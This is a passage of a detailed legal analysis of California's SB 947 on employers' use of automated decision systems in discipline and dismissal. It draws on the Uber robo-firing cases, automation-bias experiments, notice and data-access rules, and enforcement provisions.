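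It is less clear whether section 1522(c) applies when the score was only a minor factor. Its wording isn't expressly limited to primary reliance. If the manager knew the scanner was broken and still counted the score against the picker, she could argue that he used an output he could not corroborate. However, an employer can answer a charge under section 1522(c) by showing that it did not rely primarily on an ADS, which suggests that the rule covers only primary reliance. If so, an employer may knowingly use a wrong score as a minor factor.

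### Employers' complaint about the unclear line

Fisher Phillips warned in 2025 that SB 7 gave no clear guidance on the "tipping point" between relying solely and relying primarily on a system. SB 947 uses the same two words, so the warning still applies. But the ambiguity is less of a problem than it looks, because under either kind of reliance an employer complies if it properly corroborates the decision and breaks the law if it does nothing.

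The line between primary and lesser reliance causes more trouble, and employers have a fair complaint about it. Both duties apply only when the employer relied primarily on an ADS. A cautious employer can have someone check every score that plays any part in a dismissal, but it can't safely send a notice every time, because the notice has to state that the employer "primarily relied" on an ADS. If the warehouse sends one to the picker it dismissed over the forklift accidents, it makes a statement that it believes is false and that her lawyer may quote later.

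A precise definition of "primarily" would also have had problems, because vendors and employers could work around it. If the word meant more than half of the weight, a vendor could set its product to give the score 49% and advertise it as exempt from review. If a decision were exempt whenever the manager had read another document, managers would have an incentive to glance at the personnel file just to qualify. Because the word is undefined, the Labor Commissioner can consider what actually led the manager to dismiss someone, whatever the product's settings.

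The vague standard is probably harder to evade than a numerical one once an investigation begins, but it is easy to evade before that. A manager who lists four reasons for a dismissal can say that the score was the least important, and the employee, who has received no notice, will often be unable to contradict him. Legislators could have kept the vague standard and added a few examples, such as a presumption that an employer relied primarily on a tool if the employer reviewed the employee only because the tool had flagged her. SB 947 contains no such examples and does not direct any agency to write them.

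## Whether human review catches wrong decisions

SB 947 protects an employee from a wrong score only if the reviewer notices that it is wrong. For the warehouse picker, that means noticing the two-hour gap in her scans. The evidence on how reviewers behave comes mainly from European litigation over Uber drivers and from experiments in which software advises people on decisions. It gives good reason to doubt that simply having a reviewer will catch many errors, though it doesn't show what share of wrong dismissals a human check would stop.

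### Article 22 and reviewers in name only

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has forbidden some automated decisions since 2018, and like SB 947 it uses the word "solely". Article 22, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. Under the article, automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how reliably they will work.

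Under Article 22's exceptions, a company may decide by software alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The company must then offer safeguards, which may include a right to have a human step in, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. SB 947 is stricter in that it has no exception for an individual employee's consent.

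A company could try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone click "approve" on every decision. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note (Metikoš, 2023), explains that the guidelines require human involvement to be more than symbolic, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. SB 947 requires only that the reviewer be human.

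### Four Uber drivers and a team in Kraków

The best-known test of that standard involved four Uber drivers. Uber deactivated each driver's account for alleged fraud and told him the decision was final, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. Only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, arguing that software had in effect dismissed them.

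Uber replied that its staff had made the decisions. Its fraud-detection software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules to spot suspicious activity, and two members of an operational risk team then decided what to do. Internal protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud. Both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making*.

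In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of its review process and ruled that there had been meaningful human involvement. As described, the process was stricter than SB 947, which requires only one reviewer and no outside evidence.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It found Uber had not shown that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. It therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, even though Uber said two people had approved each one.

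WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Kraków, and that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which staff talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close his account for good. The summary's closing statement that every case involved meaningful human intervention is probably a mistake, because it contradicts the summary's own account of the court's reasoning and all the other reports of the ruling.

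The remaining driver lost. He didn't dispute that Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, and the court considered the interview enough to make real human involvement plausible.

The court was deciding how Uber had made its decisions, not whether the drivers had committed fraud, so its ruling doesn't show that the Kraków team missed any mistakes. Uber couldn't show whether the reviewers had studied each file carefully and kept poor records or had approved whatever the software flagged. A California employer whose reviewer takes no notes could have the same problem if it has to prove that it followed SB 947.

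An interview isn't a perfect sign of a good review either. A manager can interview a worker after making up his mind, and a careful reviewer might use location records to clear a driver without calling him. But the accused worker often knows something the data doesn't contain. The picker, for example, could have told the manager that her scanner was broken.

The Dutch ruling concerns a different law and doesn't bind California courts, but it supports reading "solely" in SB 947 to cover an employer whose manager approves a score without examining anything. For an employer defending such a case, Uber's experience also shows that a written protocol is weak evidence of what reviewers actually did.

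### What the Ola case was about

The Court of Appeal issued three linked judgments that day, only one of which concerned dismissals. In the other two, drivers wanted data about how Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, managed them. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that the drivers were a driver based in Portugal and members of the British App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU). Many accounts nonetheless describe Uber and Ola as having lost a joint "robo-firing" case.

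In 2021 the district court found that Ola used an entirely automated system to make deductions from one driver's earnings, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. No human reviewed the deductions, so the case doesn't show how well human review works.

Uber and Ola also argued that they could keep the workings of their software secret to protect their business and stop drivers from evading fraud checks. The court ruled that a complete refusal to disclose them was disproportionate. According to Metikoš, the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and roughly how much weight each carried, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons.

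But the court limited this right to decisions that were solely automated. Metikoš criticised that limit because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. The limit also means that a worker loses the right to an explanation of the algorithm if the company carries out a meaningful human check, even if the reviewer agreed with the algorithm for poor reasons. Metikoš preferred the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such information even though the decision wasn't fully automated.

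### Uber's later disputes over deactivation

On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not fully complied with the ruling. The company still owed two drivers an explanation and had run up €584,000 in penalties, with another €4,000 due for each further day. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the union that backed the drivers, reports that Uber had supplied more information only about its human review, and nothing meaningful about the software's factors or logic. Uber argued again that the dismissals had not been automated, but the judge refused to reopen the question.

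In May 2025, the Dutch government's contact point for the OECD's guidelines on responsible business closed a separate complaint about Uber. It found that Uber's deactivation practices fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and complaints handling, and recommended that drivers have access to an effective complaints process. Such a process can catch mistakes that an internal reviewer misses, because workers supply the missing facts, but by then they have already lost the work.

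The Dutch data protection authority then fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026. The case began with complaints by 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber's system had temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

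Uber has appealed and disputes part of the factual account. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and its policies included human reviews. It also said, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers its software suspended for suspected fraud.

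The fine is larger than anything in the 2023 case, but it is less useful for judging human review because the regulator found no reviewer at all, whereas the Court of Appeal had to decide whether the reviewers had done anything. SB 947 bans sole reliance on an automated system outright, so it handles the absence of a reviewer fairly well, at least for employees, but it handles an ineffective reviewer less well.

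Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amending it in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. However, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a later compromise draft in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change. EDRi, which campaigns for digital rights, welcomed this. The EU's separate Platform Work Directive adds rules for app-based workers.

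All these cases concerned app-based drivers, whom SB 947 doesn't cover if they are contractors. Of the evidence available here, these cases still come closest to a warehouse or call-centre dismissal, because companies actually used software to take away people's work and then had to explain what their reviewers had done.

### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to defer to a machine's advice even when other information contradicts it. A supervisor who is neither lazy nor hostile to the picker would still show this bias if he saw the two-hour gap in the picker's records and assumed the software had already allowed for it.

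Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), measured how closely people follow biased advice when choosing job applicants. They analysed decisions by 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, then chose three applicants to interview. Four of the applicants were similarly qualified men, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth résumé was for a different occupation, so choosing it suggested that the participant wasn't paying attention.

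Participants did this four times, with four minutes for each set of résumés. The first time, they had no AI advice. In the other three rounds, they saw simulated AI advice that treated the groups equally, had a moderate racial bias, or had a severe one, in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés. The severely biased advice recommended every applicant from one group and none from the other.

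Participants had to choose three people, and the researchers excluded trials in which a participant chose the unqualified applicant, so every remaining choice favoured either White or non-White applicants by two to one. The table gives the results for the eight high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| AI advice | How often the AI favoured White applicants | How often participants were predicted to do so |
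|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Equal treatment | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias toward White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias toward non-White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias toward non-White applicants | 0% | 9% |

Without AI advice, participants showed almost no racial preference. With moderately biased advice, their preferences closely matched the AI's, with no significant difference between the two. They resisted severely biased advice slightly but still followed it about 90% of the time. Results were similar for eight low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and usher, where participants followed severely biased advice about 85% of the time.

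Participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were still influenced by them. For high-status jobs, they were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour White applicants when the AI severely favoured non-White applicants than when they had no advice. This analysis was exploratory, so the exact figure is less certain than the main results. Neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in hiring significantly explained who resisted the AI, so an employer shouldn't assume that an experienced manager will be unaffected.

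### Why choosing résumés is different from dismissing someone

The résumé experiment measured whether people deferred to the AI, not whether they missed its mistakes. The four main applicants were about equally qualified, so a participant who took the AI's advice in one round had not chosen a worse person. The bias was visible only across many decisions. The picker's case is easier in this respect because her score contains a specific error and the scan records contain a clue to it. A reviewer who defers to an AI when choosing between equally qualified applicants might still notice a two-hour gap in those records.

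This difference also exposes a weakness in SB 947. The law has reviewers check dismissals one at a time, which is a poor way to detect discrimination. Suppose a tool flags Black employees more readily than White employees with the same records. Each flagged employee may really have missed a target, so a reviewer who sees only those files could honestly corroborate every decision. To notice the disparity, the reviewer would have to compare them with the files of employees the tool did not flag. Discrimination law still applies, but the corroboration duty does not require that comparison.

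The setting was different too. The participants earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, knew none of the applicants, and faced no consequences for a bad choice. A real manager may know that the picker is usually fast, or may worry about a lawsuit, and either should make him more careful. He may also have 60 flagged workers to review before his shift ends, or have wanted to fire one of them for months, and either would make him less careful. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

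Participants also made mistakes of their own. They chose the unqualified applicant in 345 of the original 2,300 trials, or 15%, although the AI never recommended him. If some workplace reviewers are as inattentive, they will occasionally reject correct scores as well as approve wrong ones. Rejecting a correct score harms the employee less than approving a wrong one, but it gives employers a fair reason to want competent reviewers and not just more of them.

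The researchers discarded another 429 trials, mainly because of an error in how often the simulated AI had recommended certain applicants. They kept 1,526, still a large number for a study of this kind. The effects were big enough that the basic finding looks solid for hiring, but they should not be assumed to be the same size for dismissal.

### Other experiments on human review

Wilson and colleagues report that earlier studies had inconsistent findings on whether people worsen or reduce an AI's biases. They include among these a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, which they regard as the closest to their own. In that experiment, 260 participants completed 520 hiring scenarios with a bias toward either German or Turkish applicants. Given these inconsistent findings, the 90% that Wilson and colleagues found does not establish a general rate of deference.

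The difficulty of the task seems to matter. Wilson and colleagues cite Cao and Huang, who found in 2022 that people were less likely to rely too much on an AI when the task was easy. A manager can easily check whether an employee arrived late on four mornings by comparing the times with the rota. Checking an empathy score is much harder. He would need to listen to the calls and decide whether a hoarse voice sounded cold, and he might give up and trust the score.

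Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explaining an AI's advice can help with difficult tasks. But Wilson and colleagues caution that explanations don't always reduce over-reliance, and that the type of explanation often matters. An explanation could make over-reliance worse if a manager mistakes it for evidence. For example, "below target for six consecutive hours" only restates a picker's score, but a manager could take it as a reason to dismiss the picker.

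Reviewers also differ from one another. Küper and Krämer, whose 2025 experiment Wilson and colleagues cite, emphasised the role of people's general willingness to trust and their liking for technology. SB 947 allows an employer to assign the review to the manager who chose the software, and that manager may therefore be the person least likely to question it.

These studies concern hiring or other decisions made with AI advice, not discipline. In a closer test, researchers could give supervisors real performance records, plant errors in some of them, and count how many errors the supervisors found with and without a recommendation to dismiss. They could also vary whether supervisors heard from the worker first. Such a study would be fairly cheap, and an employer could run a version on its own reviewers before July 2027.

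### Whether a weak check is worse than none

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, concludes from earlier research that people mostly cannot protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. He argues that laws requiring human oversight can therefore do harm, because they make people feel safer about using the algorithm and let its vendor and the policymakers who allowed it escape responsibility for the damage it causes.

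This could happen under SB 947. The warehouse buys a tool that can't distinguish a slow picker from a broken scanner. A supervisor approves the picker's dismissal after 30 seconds, and nobody looks into the two missing hours. The employer then sends her a notice stating that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The vendor can say that a person made the decision, the employer can cite the notice, and the picker may conclude that complaining is useless.

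Green was writing about governments, and the argument applies less directly to employers. A warehouse has its own reason not to dismiss a good picker, because it would have to find and train a replacement. But if pickers are easy to replace, it may not notice the loss when an inaccurate score leads it to dismiss a good one.

His argument is also stronger against laws that permit a system because a human will check it than against laws that, like SB 947, add a check to systems employers may already use. If a reviewer catches one broken scanner in twenty, the picker with that scanner is better off. The other nineteen pickers are worse off only if the law makes the employer rely on the tool more or makes those pickers less likely to object. That could happen, but the size of the effect is unknown.

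Defenders of human review can also reply that it fails mostly when companies do it badly. A reviewer with independent information, enough time and the power to reject a score should catch more mistakes than one who has only the score. This is plausible and close to what the European guidelines require, but it is less well tested than Green's side of the argument. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had the full résumés and could choose whomever they liked, but still followed the AI. They had about a minute for each qualified applicant, and more time might have helped. The researchers could not test that because they gave everyone the same four minutes.

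### The conditions that help and what SB 947 requires

Information from outside the system is arguably what human reviewers need most, and the Court of Appeal gave weight to the one interview Uber had held. SB 947 leaves such information optional. It also does not require anyone to ask the employee for her side before dismissing her, which is probably its most serious omission given the Uber case.

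SB 947 does better on authority, because even a junior clerk who rejects a score stops the employer from using it. This is arguably firmer than the European guidelines, under which the reviewer need only be able to change the decision. Unlike the guidelines, however, SB 947 doesn't call for the reviewer to be competent. The clerk's authority is of little use to the picker if the clerk doesn't know how the tool counts scans.

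The order of the review might matter as well. Participants in the résumé experiment treated the groups about equally when they had no advice, but began to favour one group after they saw biased advice. This suggests that a reviewer should read the picker's records and write down what he would do before looking at the recommendation. That is a reasonable inference, but only an inference, because the experiment didn't test this procedure on the same set of applicants. SB 947 neither requires nor prevents the procedure. To follow it, an employer whose tool starts every review by sending a manager a flagged name would have to hide the reason for the flag.

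Wilson and colleagues report that participants selected about 13% more applicants who didn't fit racial stereotypes if they first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with ideas such as high status. The evidence for training is weaker than that figure suggests. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the status of the job, but none of the follow-up comparisons between particular groups was significant. A five-minute test about race also wouldn't help a supervisor spot a faulty scanner. An hour of training on how the tool fails would teach him more. SB 947 requires neither kind of training.

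An employer can get some idea of whether its reviews work by counting how often reviewers reject the tool's recommendations. If a warehouse's managers have reviewed 300 recommendations and accepted all of them, the tool may be very accurate, or the managers may be approving them without checking. The employer can find out by giving the managers a few old cases in which it knows the recommendation was wrong. SB 947 doesn't require employers to keep such a count, but an employer that keeps one will have better evidence than Uber had if it has to defend its reviewers in court.

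## What dismissed or disciplined employees must be told

SB 947 lets an employer complete the human review without speaking to the employee or showing her what the reviewer looked at. Afterwards, the employer must send her a postuse notice and, if she asks, describe the data about her that the automated decision system (ADS) used. Both duties apply only when the employer relied primarily on the ADS.

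### When the notice is due and what form it takes

Section 1524, in the enacted text on GovBuddy, requires the employer to give the notice "at the time the employer informs the employee of the decision". If a manager dismisses a warehouse picker in person on Friday and sends the notice on Monday, the notice is late. Even a notice given on time comes after the company has decided, so it gives her no chance to explain beforehand that, for example, her scanner was broken. An employer that relies primarily on a score for a written warning in March, and again for a dismissal in May, must give two notices because it has made two decisions.

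The notice must be a "separate, stand-alone communication", so the employer can't include it in a severance agreement. It can be an email, a hyperlink or another written format, as long as the method is simple and easy to use. If the employer sends the notice to a work email account that it closed when it dismissed the worker, she can't read it, and the employer would struggle to argue that the method was easy to use.

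The employer must write the notice in plain language and in the language it routinely uses with employees, even if the employee reads another language better. If a warehouse issues its schedules and safety bulletins only in English, an English notice is enough for a worker who mainly reads Vietnamese. If it issues them in both English and Spanish, a Spanish speaker could reasonably expect the notice in Spanish, though section 1524 doesn't address workplaces that use two languages.

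### The four statements and a specimen

In the notice, the employer must state that it primarily relied on an automated decision system in deciding to discipline or dismiss the employee, and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the system's output. The employer must also give contact information for a human and state that it may not retaliate against the employee for using her rights.

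The contact requirement is ambiguous. The notice must tell the employee how to reach a human who can say more about the decision "and the employee's right to access a description" of her data. An employer could read this as requiring only a name and telephone number, leaving the contact person to explain the right if the employee calls. CDF Labor Law reads it as requiring the notice itself to explain the right. That reading is safer and probably better, since an employee is unlikely to call about a right she has never heard of.

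A notice to the picker could meet all four requirements in a few lines:

> **Notice about an automated decision system**
> September 14, 2027
>
> Today we told you that we are ending your employment. We primarily relied on an automated decision system to make that decision. A person reviewed the decision and corroborated the system's output. You have the right to ask us for a description of your own data that the system used. You can contact Dana Reyes in Human Resources at 555-0142 to request it or to get more information about the decision. The law forbids us to retaliate against you for using your rights under Part 5.5.5 of the California Labor Code.

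The picker learns from this that software was the main reason she lost her job, and that somebody is supposed to have checked it. She doesn't learn that her score was 71%, that the cut-off was 75%, or that the score covered a shift in which her scanner failed. She can't tell whether the reviewer read the shift log or only added up the scans. The company could send the same text to every employee it dismisses this way, changing only the date.

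The notice also doesn't have to mention the Labor Commissioner, so an employee who thinks the notice is false has to find out for herself which agency takes complaints. That is a strange omission, since the law gives employees no right to sue.

Legislators may have expected the notice to contain more than it does. In June the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis, which appears on CalMatters' bill-tracking page, described the notice as explaining how the employer made the decision. This overstated even the draft then before the committee, which required the employer to disclose that it had relied primarily on an ADS but not to give its reasons for the decision.

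The notice is still somewhat useful, because an employer in California can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason, and this may be the only written account the picker gets. It also commits the employer to two statements of fact. If she later shows that nobody reviewed her case, the company has put a false statement in writing. A human resources officer who has to send that statement may be more likely to check first that it is true.

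### A "meaningful, objective description"

Section 1522(d) gives the employee a right to request "a meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the ADS used. SB 947 defines none of those words. "Objective" presumably means that the employer should report facts, such as "568 scans", and not characterise them as, say, "poor effort". "Meaningful" is harder to interpret. If the picker asks and the warehouse replies, "The system used your scanner activity on 13 September," the description is objective but doesn't help her. If the warehouse replies that the system used 568 scans over eight hours, with none between 2 p.m. and 4 p.m., she can see at once what went wrong.

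"Meaningful" is better read as requiring more than the name of a category of data, because the name alone would tell most employees only what they already know. A warehouse picker, for example, already knows that her employer counts scans. But an employer that wants to reveal little could argue that naming the category is enough, and no court or agency has yet interpreted the phrase.

It is also doubtful whether she can find out her score, because the right covers data that the ADS used, and the 71% is its output. She could argue that SB 947 defines employee data to include information an employer inferred about her, and that a list of inputs means little without the result. Her argument is stronger if the ADS uses each week's score to calculate the next, since the earlier scores are then data that it used.

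The employer must provide the description, but SB 947 sets no deadline, so an employer could take three months and still deny having refused. The statute also doesn't require the description to be in writing, so the employer could read it out over the phone. Nor does it set how long employers must keep the data, which may be on a vendor's servers. CDF Labor Law advises employers to confirm now that they can find and produce each worker's data, and to check the data access terms in their vendor contracts.

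A court should hold that the picker keeps the right after losing her job. The right expressly covers termination decisions, and it would be nearly useless for them if it ended on dismissal. An uncooperative employer might still argue that she has lost it, since the definition of an employee is a person "employed by an employer".

The employer must anonymise other people's personal information in the description. A company can tell a call-centre agent that a customer rated her call two out of five, but must leave out the customer's name. This protects customers and colleagues, but the agent may not remember the call without more detail. The date and time would probably remind her, though they might also reveal who the customer was. In a team of three, removing a colleague's name from a peer review will not hide who wrote it. The rule governs how the employer writes the description and is not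 a ground for refusing to provide one.

### What the June draft offered

Before 21 August, the bill entitled workers to much more. The table compares the final law with the 4 June draft, as summarised in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026).

| On request | June draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's own data | Copy of the latest 12 months of data that the ADS primarily used | Description of the data that the ADS used |
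| The specific output, such as a score | Yes | Not mentioned |
| The reviewer's supporting information | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Names of the vendor and product | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Impact assessments | Copy of any completed ones | Not mentioned |
| Format | Written, in plain language, accessible away from the workplace | None set |
| Number of requests | One every 12 months | No limit |

Only the change in the last row favours employees. Under the draft, an employee who requested her data after a warning in March could not have requested it again after being dismissed in September.

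Whether the picker complains to the state, files a union grievance or asks her manager to reconsider, she has to show what was wrong with the score. A copy of her scan records would have let her find the two-hour gap herself instead of relying on the employer's description. A year of records might also have shown that she normally scanned about 95 items an hour, so 71 would look like an error rather than her usual pace. She would have needed the reviewer's supporting information just as much, because if it was only a new total of the same scan records, she could have pointed out that nobody had checked the shift log.

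The product's name would have helped others more than it helped the employee. For example, a union that saw the same tool in ten disputed dismissals could have looked for a common fault. Losing access to the impact assessments probably mattered least, because the draft did not require employers to carry any out, and an employer that had never assessed its software would have had nothing to hand over.

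Employers wanted these disclosures removed. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected to disclosing raw inputs and outputs from "proprietary systems". But a list of the times at which the picker scanned boxes records her own work and reveals almost nothing about the vendor's formula, which the vendor can fairly want to keep secret.

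The coalition accepted in the same letter that "providing a worker with an explanation for a decision is reasonable", but the final law does not clearly require one. An employer must describe the data that went into the system but doesn't have to explain why that data led to a dismissal. The contact person is there to give "more information about the decision", though section 1524 sets no minimum for what they must disclose.

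The objection about confidentiality was stronger. Opponents feared that handing over the reviewer's evidence could compromise workplace investigations or expose what colleagues had said. The Judiciary Committee replied that nothing in the bill required employers to reveal confidential communications. That reply was hasty, because the draft covered "any additional corroborating or supporting information" and listed witness interviews among its examples. The committee did suggest that McNerney might add an express exception for confidential material. That would have protected the witnesses and still given the picker her scan records, but legislators deleted the whole subdivision instead.

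### Employees who never hear about the system

Many employees whose scores contributed to their dismissal will receive no notice. SB 947 doesn't require employers to give notice before they start using a tool. The vetoed SB 7 would have required this, and state privacy regulations will require it of some businesses. SB 947 also requires no notice when the employer gave the tool's output less than primary weight. The employer is the first to judge that weight, and an employee who doesn't know about the judgment can't dispute it.

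If the warehouse dismisses the picker mainly for two forklift accidents and counts her faulty score as one more reason, it doesn't have to notify her, and she has no right to a description, because both requirements apply only when the employer relies primarily on an ADS. If she suspects that software was involved and writes to ask, SB 947 doesn't oblige the company to answer. She can still complain to the Labor Commissioner, but the employer has to justify itself only after someone shows that it used an ADS, and a notice would have been the easiest way for her to prove that.

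The gap is worse when an employer breaks the law by relying solely on a system. That employer has surely relied on it primarily too, so it owes a notice. But it can't truthfully write that a human corroborated the output, so it must either lie or send nothing, and sending nothing is easier. The employees with the strongest grounds for complaint may therefore be the least likely to receive the notice that would prompt them to complain.

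This gap dates largely from April, when legislators dropped the "assist" trigger, which would have entitled the picker in the forklift case to a notice. In a letter that the Senate privacy committee quoted, local governments complained at the time that the line between decisions the bill covers and those it doesn't "may not always be clear". They were worried about their own compliance, but an unclear line also makes it easier for an employer to decide in good faith that it doesn't have to give notice.

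SB 947 falls short of a principle that the Legislature adopted in 2023 from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the principle that people should know how and why an automated system determined an outcome, "including when the automated system is not the sole input". The bill meets only the part about knowing that a system was involved, and only for decisions where the system was the main input.

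It is unclear how many workers already know about the tools that score them. Supporters of AB 1898, a separate 2026 bill on workplace notices, cited an ExpressVPN study in which only 22% of workers were aware of when their employers monitored them. ExpressVPN sells privacy software, and workers may know they are monitored without knowing when. Most workers in Hertel-Fernandez's national survey described some electronic monitoring. But a picker who knows that her scanner records her work may not know that a program uses those records to recommend dismissing her.

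### The objection that wider notice would cover innocuous tools

AB 1898 would have filled much of the gap. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1898 (Schultz)* (2026), it would have required employers to tell workers about a workplace AI tool at least 90 days before first using it, and to tell new workers when they were hired. The notice would have covered the tool's purpose, the data it collected, the kinds of decision it might affect, and any quota it measured. The bill died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It would have applied only to tools that use artificial intelligence, so a simpler program that counted scans might not have been covered.

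Employers objected that the bill's definitions covered many low-risk tools and would produce an unmanageable number of notices. The privacy committee thought this argument might persuade Newsom, who had complained that SB 7's notices would cover innocuous tools. It is a good objection to requiring notice before use, since workers may stop reading notices that arrive too often.

This argument is much weaker against a notice that employers send only when they discipline someone. A hotel would not have to tell anyone about its room-assignment software, and few employees are disciplined often enough to tire of the notices. The requirement would still burden employers, who would have to find out which scores each manager had looked at, and a factory that issues hundreds of routine attendance warnings a year would send a lot of notices. But legislators could have limited the wider notice to dismissals.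 They could also have raised the threshold only for the human review, which takes a manager's time, and kept the lower threshold for the notice, which is only a few sentences long.

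## Enforcement, penalties and the burden of proof

Workers can't sue under SB 947, so a worker who thinks her employer broke it has to persuade a public agency to take up her case. The agency's main enforcement tool is a penalty of $500 per violation. The act makes the case easier to prove by requiring the employer to justify its actions once the agency shows that the employer used an automated decision system.

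### From a complaint to a citation

The picker would normally start by complaining to the Labor Commissioner. SB 947 sets no deadline for complaining, but the older Labor Code procedures it borrows may set one. Section 1526.1 of the enacted text on GovBuddy allows the Commissioner to investigate, issue a citation or file a civil action.

Until 21 August, the bill would have required the Commissioner to enforce it, as the successive digests on CalMatters' bill-tracking page show. It now says the Commissioner "may" do so. The Commissioner can therefore decline to pursue the picker's complaint, and SB 947 gives the picker no way to challenge that decision.

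During an investigation, the Commissioner may order temporary relief to "mitigate a violation or maintain the status quo". If a warehouse were about to dismiss 60 pickers based on a ranking no one had checked, the Commissioner could presumably order it to wait. It is less clear whether the Commissioner could order an employer to temporarily reinstate a worker it had already dismissed, because the employer could argue that the dismissal is now the status quo. Such an order would fit better under mitigating the violation.

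An employer can contest a citation through the same procedures as other labor citations. If it loses, it owes the penalty, but SB 947 doesn't mention back pay or reinstatement. CDF Labor Law told employers shortly before the signing that the remedies included reinstatement, but that power would have to come from the procedures SB 947 borrows. The penalty may not help the picker either, since the Assembly Appropriations Committee expected the revenue to cover part of the state's enforcement costs. She could therefore win her case without getting her job back or receiving any money.

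### Public prosecutors, whose main power expires in 2029

Public prosecutors can also enforce SB 947 in court. The term covers the attorney general, district attorneys, city attorneys, county counsel and other city or county prosecutors, according to LegalFina's *Section § 180*, which reproduces the relevant chapter of the Labor Code. An arbitration agreement between the picker and her employer can't block a case by a prosecutor or the Labor Commissioner.

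Under Justia's *CA Labor Code § 181* (2025), a prosecutor must give the Labor Commissioner's division 14 days' notice before suing, but forgetting to do so doesn't give the employer a defence. Most local prosecutors can act only on violations within their own area. Money recovered goes first to workers who are owed wages, damages or penalties, and the remaining civil penalties go to the state's General Fund. If the prosecutor wins, the employer must also pay reasonable attorney's fees.

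Section 181 expires on 1 January 2029, only 18 months after SB 947 becomes operative. Cases already in court can continue. SB 947 has no expiry date, so unless legislators extend section 181, the act will still provide for prosecutors to enforce it through a chapter that has lost its central provision. A prosecutor could argue that SB 947 gives enough authority by itself, or use the state's unfair competition law, which section 181 does not affect. The Labor Commissioner's powers under SB 947 don't depend on section 181.

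The attorney general might not use this power before it expires. The state Department of Justice told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it was unlikely to bring civil actions to enforce the bill. That leaves local prosecutors, some of whom also represent public employers. A county counsel is very unlikely to sue her own county for dismissing a clerk because of an automated score. The Assembly Judiciary Committee expected the Commissioner and prosecutors to pursue only "the most egregious cases".

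### What the employer has to prove

In most civil cases, the side that sues has to prove its claim. Section 1526.1(c) shifts part of that burden to the employer under SB 947's rules on sole and primary reliance and its ban on using an output that failed its check. The agency must first show that the employer used an ADS to make the decision. The employer must then show either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the review and notice rules.

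If the picker received a postuse notice, the agency has written evidence for the first step of its case. The employer has also admitted that it relied primarily on the automated system, so it can only argue that someone properly corroborated her 71% score. A warehouse that kept no record of its reviews would have to rely on the reviewer's memory of one file among 60, perhaps a year later.

Without a notice, the agency needs other evidence that the manager used the score, such as an email containing it or a log showing that the manager opened the picker's page that morning. The agency doesn't have to prove how much the score mattered. The employer has to prove that the manager relied mainly on something else, such as the picker's two forklift accidents, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

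Employers have some reason to dislike this rule, because it is hard to prove that a manager did not rely on something. But the employer holds the scan records, the emails and the manager's notes, and if the agency had to prove primary reliance, an employer could protect itself by writing nothing down.

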